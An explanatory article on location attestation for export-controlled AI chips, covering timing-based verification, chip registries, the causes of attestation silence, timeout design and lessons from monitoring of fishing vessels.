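# Interpreting AI chips that stop attesting their location

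## How a chip proves where it is, and why it can fall silent

AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, usually just called "chips", are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers those controls, has few ways to find out where a chip ends up running. Location attestation is a proposed way to check. Each chip would periodically send a signed reply that proves its identity and lets a verifier work out the farthest it could be from known points. The verifier could be the chipmaker, the exporter, an auditor or a government.

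Suppose the verifier's registry in such a scheme lists 200 chips at a data centre in a permitted country. All 200 sent the expected attestations last month, but none has this month. The owner may have scrapped them, switched them off, or moved them to a building with no outside connection. Somebody may also have diverted them, which means passing them to a user whom the export authorization does not allow. The scheme exists to catch diversion, but silence means that an expected attestation did not arrive, whatever the cause. This example is invented because no operator of such a scheme seems to have published figures on how many chips fall silent, or why.

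Diversion is a real possibility. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and that these set a minimum. Totals above that minimum come from statistical models that must assume what share of smuggling stays hidden, which no one can observe. The true total is twice the known one if half stays hidden, and ten times the known one if nine-tenths does.

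### The key, the challenge and the clock

GPS signals reach poorly into data centres, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. Locating a chip by its internet address is no safer than using GPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore favours a method based on how long a message takes to travel.

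The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip, in protected storage meant to keep even the owner from reading it. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, typically an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused. The landmark server times the exchange on its own clock, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's clock.

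Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds (half the round trip), then the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark server, in kilometres, is

D = T × 200

IAPS works through two cases using times measured between real data centres. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. Part of North Korea is within that distance, but IAPS discounts it because the country's internet links are so poor that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms. In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs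 it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km, so the verifier can no longer rule out China.

The second result doesn't place the chip in China either. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, less than a third of the calculated limit, and a chip in Tokyo behind a bad connection could return the same 24 ms because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, a little longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. A slow reply is therefore only weak evidence of where a chip is, although a quick one is strong evidence that it is nearby. IAPS suggests that the verifier set a hard time limit and treat the location as unresolved if the reply takes longer. For a landmark server 1,000 km from the nearest forbidden territory, the formula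 gives a limit of 5 ms one way.

Silence is the extreme case of a slow reply. Without a reply, the verifier has no T, so it can't put a limit on D or rule out any country. It also learns less than it would from a slow reply, which at least proves that the chip exists, works and still holds its key.

An owner who wants to cheat can always delay a reply, but speeding one up is harder. IAPS worries about "dark fibre", private cable that an owner can lease to avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. This can fool a scheme that converts typical internet delays into distances, but not a formula based on the speed of light in fibre, because light moves no faster in a private cable. Radio and laser signals do travel faster through air or space than light does in fibre, so it is safer to calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed.

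At the higher, more cautious speed, the Tokyo chip's 4.665 ms allows a distance of about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai, so an honest chip fails the test. Based on some experiments with real delay times, IAPS expects such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases. More landmark servers closer to the chips would help. IAPS thinks several dozen would cover the world for this purpose and estimates the whole cost at under $1 million for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nobody had built such a network when either estimate was made.

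Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared timed replies with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections. These results depend on what the modellers assumed about smugglers.

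### Power, a network and permission

Location attestation requires the chip to have electricity, a network connection and an owner who lets it respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method starts to work only once the chips are in a data centre and online. A chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse cannot take part in the exchange, so the method cannot detect a diversion between export and installation. The same must be true of a chip that goes back into storage after two years of regular replies.

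Location verification needs the owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw at will. IAPS says its scheme does not allow unilateral monitoring, but lets owners make claims about their chips that others can check. The report names two ways to attack location verification, faking the reply and blocking it. Faking takes some skill. In experiments by Gill and colleagues that IAPS cites, attackers who added delays could shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Larger shifts would require different delays for different landmark servers, all consistent over time. Blocking takes only a firewall rule or an unplugged cable. A verifier who ignores silence therefore leaves the easiest form of evasion open, but treating every silence as guilt will lead to false accusations when routers fail.

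### The list of chips that ought to answer

A verifier who receives 9,800 replies needs the chip registry to know that 10,000 were due. As IAPS describes it, a registry entry might hold a unique identifier such as a serial number, the name of the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where the chip is supposed to run.

While chips are still replying, the registry also gives the verifier a declared location to test each reply against, which makes faking a location much harder. A smuggler in Kaliningrad can make a chip appear to be in Gdansk, about 100 km away, by slowing its replies a little. A smuggler in South Africa whose chip is registered in Canada would have to slow the replies so much that the delay would look absurd. To cheat on a large scale, a smuggler therefore needs many chips registered near their real destinations.

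The registry also lets the verifier group chips, for instance by buyer or shipping company, which IAPS thinks regulators would prefer to watching chips one at a time. For the 200 chips, the registry could show whether they share an owner and a building or have nothing in common except that they stopped attesting.

BIS does not yet have such a list. Its licence applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that these show total exports over the years, not what is on a site today. The general record-keeping rule for exporters does not cover inventory logs, though operators with Data Center Validated End User status must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They concede that covering chips re-exported from third countries would require cooperation from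 re-exporters and foreign governments, some of whom may refuse.

An early IAPS report says location verification could reveal suspicious chips, including those that never report, those whose position nobody can estimate, those that claim to be somewhere absurd such as the middle of the ocean, and those that used to report but "have ceased doing so". Regulators could then focus their investigations on these chips or, if the hardware allowed it, slow them down or disable them. The report doesn't specify how long a chip must be silent to count as having ceased, so a chip that has missed one reply and a chip that has been quiet for a year would both fit the description.

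### What runs today

The closest thing to a working scheme is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from Nvidia. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers could install themselves, and stressed that its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. When the service became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia said it covered inventory, health checks, alerts, and the integrity and attestation of the chips.

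The data come from an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), it records the chips' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory, as well as data on the server's processor, disk, network and driver versions. Cryptographic attestation works only on Blackwell and later chips, so the agent can record the temperature of an H100, from the older Hopper generation, but the H100 cannot prove its identity through attestation. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check based on communication delays to its own servers, which will reportedly also begin with Blackwell. Someone has already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

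In November 2026 Nvidia began to make the service a requirement for some companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on November 6 that computing providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The software is the same, so there is no reason to think it collects anything different there. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the overhaul is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

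Providers have a commercial reason to cooperate. BIS had just begun to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the firm would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if promising to use it helped customers win approval.

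Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, by Nvidia's count. The estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone is over four times that. Many smuggled chips have probably never been monitored by an agent, in which case their lack of reports doesn't count as falling silent, because no one expected any.

If a chip has an agent, the software records when that agent last checked in. Nvidia changed the inventory label for this time from "last updated" to "last seen" to make its meaning clear. According to a later entry in the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the field reflects the agent's latest heartbeat while a server is online and its offline status otherwise. Each agent covers a whole server, so with eight chips to a server, a common arrangement, the 200 silent chips would be 25 silent agents. An administrator who uninstalled the agent would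 produce the same gap as one who cut the server's power. The agent also has an offline mode that writes its data to local files, so a site with no outside connection could hold months of readings that the verifier never receives.

Neither the report on Southeast Asia nor the passage on Fleet Intelligence in Nvidia's November 30 announcement mentions a consequence for a chip that stops reporting, or how long it could be silent before facing one. The owner can request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, which should make the list hard to alter afterwards. For the 200 chips, an auditor with access to the inventory would find a last-seen time for each server, but would have to decide alone whether three weeks is too long.

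## What silence can mean: scrapped, switched off, air-gapped or diverted

A last-seen time shows when a chip went silent, but not why. The chip may have been scrapped, switched off, air-gapped or diverted, and two of these can be true at once.

### Four cases and five questions

A chip is scrapped when nobody can make it compute again, because it has either failed beyond repair or been destroyed. Taking a chip out of service doesn't count as scrapping it, since a chip its owner calls "retired" may still work. Even a scrapped board may yield reusable parts.

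A chip is switched off when it works but has no electricity. It may be a spare on a shelf, part of a stockpile in a warehouse, or one of thousands in a building that has lost power.

A chip is air-gapped when it works and has power, but its site has no connection to outside networks. It can train models continuously without exchanging any messages with a landmark server. Some operators have good reasons for an air gap, such as cybersecurity, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how location checks could work at these data centres. The verifier also receives nothing when a firewall blocks a chip's attestations, but that chip is not air-gapped because its site is still connected to outside networks.

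A chip is diverted when it goes to a place, a user or a use that its export authorization does not allow. This can happen without the chip crossing a border or even leaving its rack, for example when a permitted company quietly sells its servers to a restricted one. A thief can also divert chips, in which case the registered owner is a victim.

"Scrapped", "switched off" and "air-gapped" describe the condition of the hardware and its connections, whereas "diverted" describes its legal position. Five questions keep these matters apart:

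1. Is the chip intact, so that it could compute and sign a challenge if it had power and a connection?
2. Does it have power?
3. Can it reach the verifier?
4. Where is it?
5. Who holds it, and with what authorization?

| Case | Intact? | Powered? | Can reach the verifier? | Where? | Holder and authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | No | Irrelevant | No | Anywhere | Lawful or not |
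| Switched off | Yes | No | No | Anywhere | Lawful or not |
| Air-gapped | Yes | Yes | No | Any site without an outside connection | Lawful or not |
| Diverted | Usually | Yes or no | Yes or no | Often a forbidden country, sometimes the declared address | The authorization does not cover the place, the holder or the use |

Silence usually means that a chip is broken, unpowered or cut off from the verifier, but it does not show which. It also gives no direct evidence of where the chip is or who has it, which is what BIS needs to know.

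A silent chip may be scrapped, switched off or air-gapped, and in each case it may or may not have been diverted. That makes at least six kinds of silent chip, and some should worry a regulator much more than others. A smuggled chip that burned out last year is diverted and scrapped, so it can't be used again. A smuggled chip in a crate in Shenzhen is diverted and switched off, and could be running next week. If the same chip is running in a Chinese laboratory with no outside connection, it is diverted and air-gapped, and is already doing the computing that export controls are meant to prevent. A chip in a Japanese company's isolated computer room may also be air-gapped and be there legally.

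### Silence with nothing wrong with the chip

A chip can stop attesting without any change to the chip itself. A technician may accidentally block the attestations while tightening a firewall. The site's internet connection or the verifier's servers may go down, or a firmware update may fail. The owner may return a server to have its power supply repaired, with eight working chips still inside. The owner may also lawfully resell the chips to a buyer who has not yet enrolled in the scheme. Those chips may be intact, powered and online, and fail to attest only because nobody has set them up to do so.

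The number of chips that stop together is a clue to the cause. A fault at the verifier's end would silence chips belonging to many owners. So would an attack that knocked the landmark servers offline, which O'Gara and colleagues warn is possible. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to deliver the location check as a firmware update, so a bad release could silence every chip that installed it. A firewall change or a cut cable is more likely to affect one site, as with the 200 chips.

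Whole sites sometimes go down. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every three and a half months, on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two and a tornado one. Not all of these would have stopped attestations, since a chip may still be able to respond when the file system is broken.

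Single servers fail more often but are usually back within hours. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the Delta study, estimates that a server with A100 chips was available 99.4% of the time and one with H100s 99.3%, an average of nine to ten minutes of downtime a day. If the same held for a registry of 10,000 chips, 60 to 70 of them would be out of service at any moment. The expected repair took 0.88 hours for an A100 server and 2.2 hours for an H100 server, though two incidents traced in detail took 19 and 23 hours. The number of silent chips would probably be lower than 60 to 70, because the estimate assumes that every critical error takes a server down. In practice, operators often let other jobs on the server finish before they reboot it, and its healthy chips could presumably still reply during that time.

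Data center operators also have to interpret missing signals. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Software on each server checks for particular faults every five minutes. If a server stops responding to those checks altogether, the scheduler (the program that assigns work) detects only a missing heartbeat and logs a catch-all failure. The server then stays out of use until staff have fixed it. So even an operator with physical access may at first know only that a server has stopped responding, and have to look for the cause. A verifier abroad starts with equally little information and can't go and inspect the hardware.

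Meta has also published the causes of interruptions to a much larger training job, on about 32,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. For the 25 servers that hold the 200 silent chips, that would mean one interruption every 17 days. But an interruption doesn't necessarily silence a chip. The largest single cause, at 23%, was faulty memory on the chips, and a chip with bad memory may still be able to sign a challenge. Maintenance, reboots, operating-system faults and bad switches or cables are more likely to cut a server off. They account for 155 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's table, or about one every eleven weeks for 25 servers. If each affected only one server, it would silence eight of the 200 chips.

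The same data show how a part unrelated to the AI chip can stop a server. A firmware bug was forcing storage drives into read-only mode and causing a growing number of drive failures.

Network faults inside the data centre seem to be rarer still. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches failed each month, and 0.051% of the switches had critical errors or crashed. Many of these faults might not affect attestation. In the Meta research clusters, the chips exchange training data over one network, while scheduling and storage traffic use another. Attestations would probably use the second network, so a fault in the first could halt a training job without stopping the chips from attesting.

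A network change can also make a chip that still responds appear to have moved. IAPS notes that new connections at a data centre, or changes in the wider internet, can lengthen or shorten a chip's response delay just as a move would.

### How often operators replace chips

All the faults above are temporary or repairable. For permanent failures, Avellar and Grunewald give a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or nine chips in every 2,000. They use this rate to argue that recalling a few chips for inspection would add little to the swaps that data centres already make.

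The figure comes from Delta, although Cui and colleagues do not state it as a yearly rate. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, using error codes from the system logs, job histories from the scheduler and readings that the monitoring software took from every chip each minute. In that time the operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults. Multiplying chips by days gives about 1,340 chip-years of operation, so the rate is

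6 ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.45% a year

Six replacements are a small sample for estimating a rate. If failures occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.97% a year. Only two of the six were H100s, which resemble today's controlled chips more closely.

Delta may also have put less strain on its chips than a commercial site would. After the system opened, the A100s averaged 51% utilization and the H100s 41%, with liquid cooling. The count also leaves out the testing phase before the opening, when critical errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators were already replacing hardware. The H100s were a special version, built into one module with the server's main processor, and the researchers caution that ordinary H100s may fail differently.

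Two smaller fleets offer a comparison. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips over 55 days, while they trained a Korean language model and ran at above 99% utilization for long stretches. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers 128 second-hand V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, over a year. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the counts in each source.

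| Fleet | Chips | Time observed | Chips replaced | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% |
| Lablup, B200 | 504 | 55 days | 1 | 1.3% |
| *DumpsterCluster*, V100 | 128 | 1 year | 1 | 0.8% |

The rates for the B200s and V100s are each based on a single chip. Lablup's one replacement is consistent with almost any true rate up to about 7% a year. The table supports little more than a rough estimate that permanent failures occur at around 1% a year or less, and the data are too sparse to justify quoting rates to two decimal places.

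The one B200 had logged no error code when its server stopped detecting it. The only warning was that the chip had been replacing weak rows of its memory, slowly at first and then quickly, for a total of 254. Nvidia tells operators they can ignore the errors behind such repairs because the hardware corrects them. Under an attestation scheme, this chip's reports would have stopped without explanation while those from the other seven chips in its server continued. The Lablup cluster recorded 17 failure events in all, two of which were unreachable servers.

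Other published rates look far higher because they count different things. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failures at 2–5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. The paper doesn't say what the percentage is a share of, and a server has many parts that can break. If it were a share of chips, the annual rate would be 24–60%, which is hard to reconcile with any fleet in the table. In the second-hand cluster, eight of the year's 58 incidents required new hardware: five processors, two network cards and one AI chip. The other 50 needed only a restart or a reset. On Delta, the operators logged more than 16,000 critical errors but replaced six chips.

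Large operators must know their own rates much better. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks the rate of hardware swaps, training failures and unplanned downtime for its Nvidia chips and its newer AMD ones. The AMD fleet started out worse on these measures and has been catching up, so a verifier should expect newly introduced chips to go silent for innocent reasons more often than established ones.

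At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, a registry of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, or fewer than four a month. Among 200 chips, the expected loss is less than one a year. Independent hardware failures therefore can't explain why all 200 stopped attesting in the same month. The stoppage must have had a common cause, such as a lost connection, a shutdown or the chips being moved.

A replaced chip may not have been scrapped. The two H100s with memory faults might still have been able to sign a challenge when the operators removed them. A faulty chip may also go back to the manufacturer, which may repair it. The replacement has a different identity but the same location, so the registry shows one chip disappearing and another appearing at about the same time.

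### Retirement and resale

Owners also take working chips out of service, probably many more than they lose to failure. ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of a US programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers, lists Delta's chips as in service from September 2022 to August 2027, a planned life of about five years. One academic machine can't represent commercial data centres, but its planned life can serve as an illustration. If every owner kept chips for five years and a registry of 10,000 had an even spread of ages, 2,000 chips would leave service each year, over forty times as many as would fail.

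Owners would also retire chips in batches. An owner who bought 200 chips in one order may well retire them all in one week, and the verifier would see the same sudden silence as if a smuggler had taken them.

A chip can be used again after its owner retires it. The second-hand cluster ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on V100s that cost about $60 each. Each of those chips presumably had an earlier owner who was finished with it. If an attestation scheme had covered them, they would have gone silent when the first owner unplugged them and stayed silent until the new owner enrolled them. A chip sold on to a restricted buyer would look the same during that gap.

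A chip may also send no attestations at the start of its life, while it waits in its crate for a building or a power supply. Whether this counts as silence depends on when attestations are first due. If they are due from delivery, a construction delay will fill the verifier's list of silent chips with ones that haven't been installed. Counting only from a chip's first attestation avoids this, but a chip that somebody diverts before installation will then never appear on the list.

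### Diverted chips that still answer

A chip can also be diverted without ever falling silent. The simplest way needs no forgery. Suppose a restricted company secretly buys a permitted data centre and leaves the chips running. They go on answering from their declared address, with genuine signatures and correct delays. The delay reveals nothing about who owns the building. (Remote rental is a separate matter. Avellar and Grunewald write of cloud access as something that the export rules might cover in future.)

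To make a diverted chip appear to be at its permitted site, somebody has to fake its identity or its timing. A signature identifies a chip only as long as the secret key stays inside it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a second device holding a copied key could answer from the permitted site while the real chip worked elsewhere. The verifier would keep receiving valid replies without interruption.

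The chip's protected storage is meant to prevent such copying, but Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but far from a trial on thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat the method.

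The timing measurement depends on the landmark servers as well as the chip. The speed-of-light limit does not help if somebody has tampered with a server's clock. Avellar and Grunewald note that an adversary who controls a landmark server can falsify the travel times. O'Gara and colleagues recommend many well-guarded servers and repeated measurements, and cite one method that still works when some of the servers are compromised.

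Faking replies takes more skill than pulling out a cable, so chips held by the smugglers best able to do it are the least likely to appear on a list of silent chips. Most chips on the list will be retired, in broken servers, or held by forgetful buyers or less capable smugglers. If a regulator punishes silence more heavily, faking becomes more attractive to anyone who can manage it.

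## Timeouts: what a missed deadline shows

The auditor of the 200 silent chips had no rule for deciding whether three weeks of silence was too long. A timeout sets in advance how long a chip may stay silent before there is a response, such as an email to the owner, an inspection or the loss of the chip's computing power.

A stricter timeout detects diversion sooner but raises more false alarms. The verifier can adjust this tradeoff with four settings. The interval between checks sets how often a chip has to answer. The miss allowance is the number of unanswered checks that raises a flag. The grace period gives the owner time to explain the missed checks or get the chip answering again before the flag has consequences. The fourth setting is whether the verifier judges each chip separately or all the chips on a site together.

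### Counting false alarms

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, each of which must answer once a day. Each honest chip misses 1% of its checks, and every miss is independent of every other. These numbers are assumptions, though 1% is not far from the 0.6–0.7% of the time that servers on the Delta supercomputer were out of service. If N is the number of chips, p the chance of a miss and k the number of misses in a row that raises a flag, then

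false flags per day ≈ N × pᵏ

| Misses in a row before a flag | False flags | Time from silence to flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 a day | Up to 1 day |
| 2 | 10 a day | 1 to 2 days |
| 3 | 1 every 10 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 4 | 1 every 2.7 years | 3 to 4 days |

Waiting for a third miss delays detection by two days but removes 99.99% of the false alarms, which looks well worth the delay. Checking every hour instead of every day looks better still, because a three-miss rule would then catch a chip that stops attesting within three hours, and the formula gives only 2.4 false flags a day.

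Real misses come in runs, however, because a broken server stays broken until somebody fixes it. On Delta, the expected repair time for an H100 server was 2.2 hours. During a repair of that length, a chip would miss at most one daily check but two or three hourly ones, so hourly checks would flag a lot of ordinary repairs. IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. It also notes that most denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to knock it offline, last only hours. A timeout of a day or more would outlast most of them.

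Longer timeouts filter out temporary glitches, but they can't remove the flags for chips that will never respond again. At Delta's replacement rate, more than one in a group of 100,000 chips would fail permanently each day, and with five-year working lives, about 55 more would retire each day. Under the three-miss rule, flags from these innocent failures and retirements would outnumber those from chance misses by more than 500 to one. The verifier therefore still needs some other way to explain why chips have permanently stopped responding.

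### When a whole site goes quiet

The formula is even less accurate when one fault stops many chips from responding. Suppose the 100,000 chips sit in 50 data centres of 2,000 each, and one centre loses its connection long enough to miss three daily checks. The verifier gets 2,000 flags at once, as many as the formula predicts for 55 years.

Delta had a system-wide outage about every three and a half months. If each of the 50 sites had outages at that rate, there would be one somewhere about every two days. Most would presumably end before the third missed check. Even if only one in fifty lasted that long, the verifier would still receive an average of 19 false flags a day, nearly 190 times the figure in the table.

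If the verifier judges the site as a whole, it can ask one owner one question instead of following up on those 2,000 flags separately. It can also act sooner. At the site with 200 chips, the verifier would expect two misses on a normal day. If chips missed checks independently, ten or more would miss on the same day about once in 68 years. The verifier could therefore set the alarm at ten misses and act on the first day, without waiting for a third miss.

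The 68-year figure depends heavily on chips failing independently. If the 200 chips sit eight to a server and a fault always takes out the whole server, two broken servers are enough to make 16 chips miss their checks. With 1% of servers down on any day, that happens about every 39 days, even though each chip still misses 1% of its checks, as before. A verifier who sets thresholds from the average miss rate alone will therefore get them badly wrong, and nobody seems to have published the data needed to do better.

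A site rule also makes theft easier to hide. If someone removes 20 chips during an outage of 2,000, the alarm is the same as it would be without the theft, and the owner's explanation for the outage may satisfy the verifier about all 2,000 chips. The verifier therefore has to check each chip once the site reconnects.

### How far a chip can travel

With a three-miss rule and a seven-day grace period, nine or ten days pass between a chip going silent and any consequence. That is long enough to move the chip between Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, a distance of about 2,500 km, which takes four hours by air or around four days by container ship. An airliner flying at 900 km/h could reach the far side of the world in 22 hours.

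After a day of silence, a chip could be anywhere. Shortening the timeout hardly helps. To keep a chip on a lorry doing 80 km/h within 100 km of its data centre, someone would have to notice the silence and stop the lorry within 75 minutes. A timeout short enough to allow this would produce more false alarms than the verifier could handle.

The timeout can start an investigation while the evidence is still recent. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by 5G radio, cites two American prosecutions. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over shipments that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a California server business over more than $300 million of servers. In both cases investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later, compared with ten days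 for the timeout.

### Reading the pattern of a silence

The pattern of missed deadlines gives some clues to the cause. If one chip stops responding while the other seven in its server keep responding, that chip has probably failed. The server evidently has power and a connection, and a thief would usually take more than one chip.

A rack that stops attesting all at once suggests a tripped breaker, a failed switch or a new firewall rule. If servers drop out a few at a time over two weeks, people are probably removing them, either to retire them or to smuggle them. But a careful smuggler would cut the network first, so that all the chips stopped together and it looked like an outage.

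Other events can make a silence more or less suspicious. A silence after a reported sale is normal. One that begins the day after a regulator announces an inspection is harder to excuse, though the owner may be catching up on overdue maintenance.

A chip that comes back online can attest again, which shows the verifier where it is now. The length of the gap limits where it could have been in the meantime. In an hour it can't have gone far, but in two weeks it could have spent ten days computing in another country. After an outage, the chips that don't come back deserve the most attention. If 190 of 200 chips resume and ten stay silent, the outage explains when the ten stopped but not why they are still missing. Ordinary hardware failure is unlikely to explain losing ten at once, although a power cut can damage servers.

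These inferences are plausible, but no attestation scheme has published the data to test them. Researchers have tested similar ones on ships.

### Ships that stop signalling

Many fishing vessels carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the vessel's identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the broadcasts, so researchers can also use them to follow fishing fleets. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three causes for gaps in the signal: too many vessels transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and crews deliberately switching the transponder off.

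In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, published in *Science Advances*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) tried to pick out the deliberate gaps in 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent from 2017 to 2019. They first excluded gaps that poor reception could easily explain. They ignored everything within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded signals interfere with each other and reception switches from ground stations to satellites. They also excluded areas where satellites picked up ten or fewer positions per vessel per day. Finally, they dropped gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies over the day.

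For the remaining gaps, they looked at how well the satellites had received each vessel's signal just before it went quiet. They tested several thresholds against another satellite company's labelled set of disabling events and chose 14 positions in the preceding 12 hours. If a vessel with a signal that strong disappears, the receiver is unlikely to be at fault.

The method found 55,368 suspected disabling events, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. In testing, it wrongly labelled 3.72% of the innocent gaps as deliberate. About 14% of the gaps it labelled deliberate were innocent, even after the researchers had removed the hardest cases.

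A chip verifier could copy the approach by counting a silence as suspicious only where a reply would almost certainly have got through. The chip would need a clean record and a site with good connections, and its neighbours would still have to be answering. The verifier would have to leave other silences unclassified rather than clear them. It would also need a labelled set of known diversions to tune the thresholds, and none seems to exist for chips.

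Even a deliberate silence may be lawful. In the waters that Welch and colleagues studied, more than 40% of vessels were suspected of disabling their transponders at least once. Near Alaska, American trawlers were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, while US authorities continued to track them through a separate system. Tuna vessels disabled their transponders more often near pirates. Other vessels had worse reasons, such as the *Oyang 77*, which disabled its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing there illegally.

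Deliberate silence can account for a small share of missing signals. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most unseen fishing activity to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage, and 11–16% to deliberate disabling of tracking devices. The deliberate share of missed chip deadlines could be much higher or lower.

### What fisheries do about a lost signal

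Besides using AIS, many regulators require a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports to the authorities and which the crew may not lawfully switch off. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and other migratory fish, has a VMS timeout with a series of steps, set out in its *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026).

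When two scheduled position reports in a row don't arrive from a vessel, the commission's staff try to restore the signal. If they can't, the country whose flag the vessel flies tells the captain to report its position manually every six hours. After 30 days without automatic reports, that country must order the vessel to stop fishing and return to port. The vessel can't fish on the high seas again until the staff confirm that its tracking unit works. In exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite malfunction, the flag country can allow 15 more days, with a manual report every four hours.

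A US regulation reproduced by FindLaw is stricter for a vessel already in port, and requires the owner to repair or replace the unit before the vessel leaves.

The commission also tries to separate explained silences from unexplained ones. Under the August 2026 draft of WCPFC's *Commission VMS Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)*, flag countries can record why a vessel is not reporting, or give notice in advance. The vessel may be in port with its unit switched off, for instance, or fishing outside the commission's area. Email alerts list the vessels whose silence nobody has explained. Staff also ask whether the unit still reaches the flag country's own system. If it does, the fault must be in the link to the commission. A chip verifier could likewise check whether a chip that has stopped attesting still reports to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence or another monitoring service.

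A registry needs explanations for silence because many silent entries are normal. According to WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), 1,850 vessels were reporting to the commission in mid-2026, about 58% of the active registered fleet. Silence alone is not a good reason to suspect the other 42% or so.

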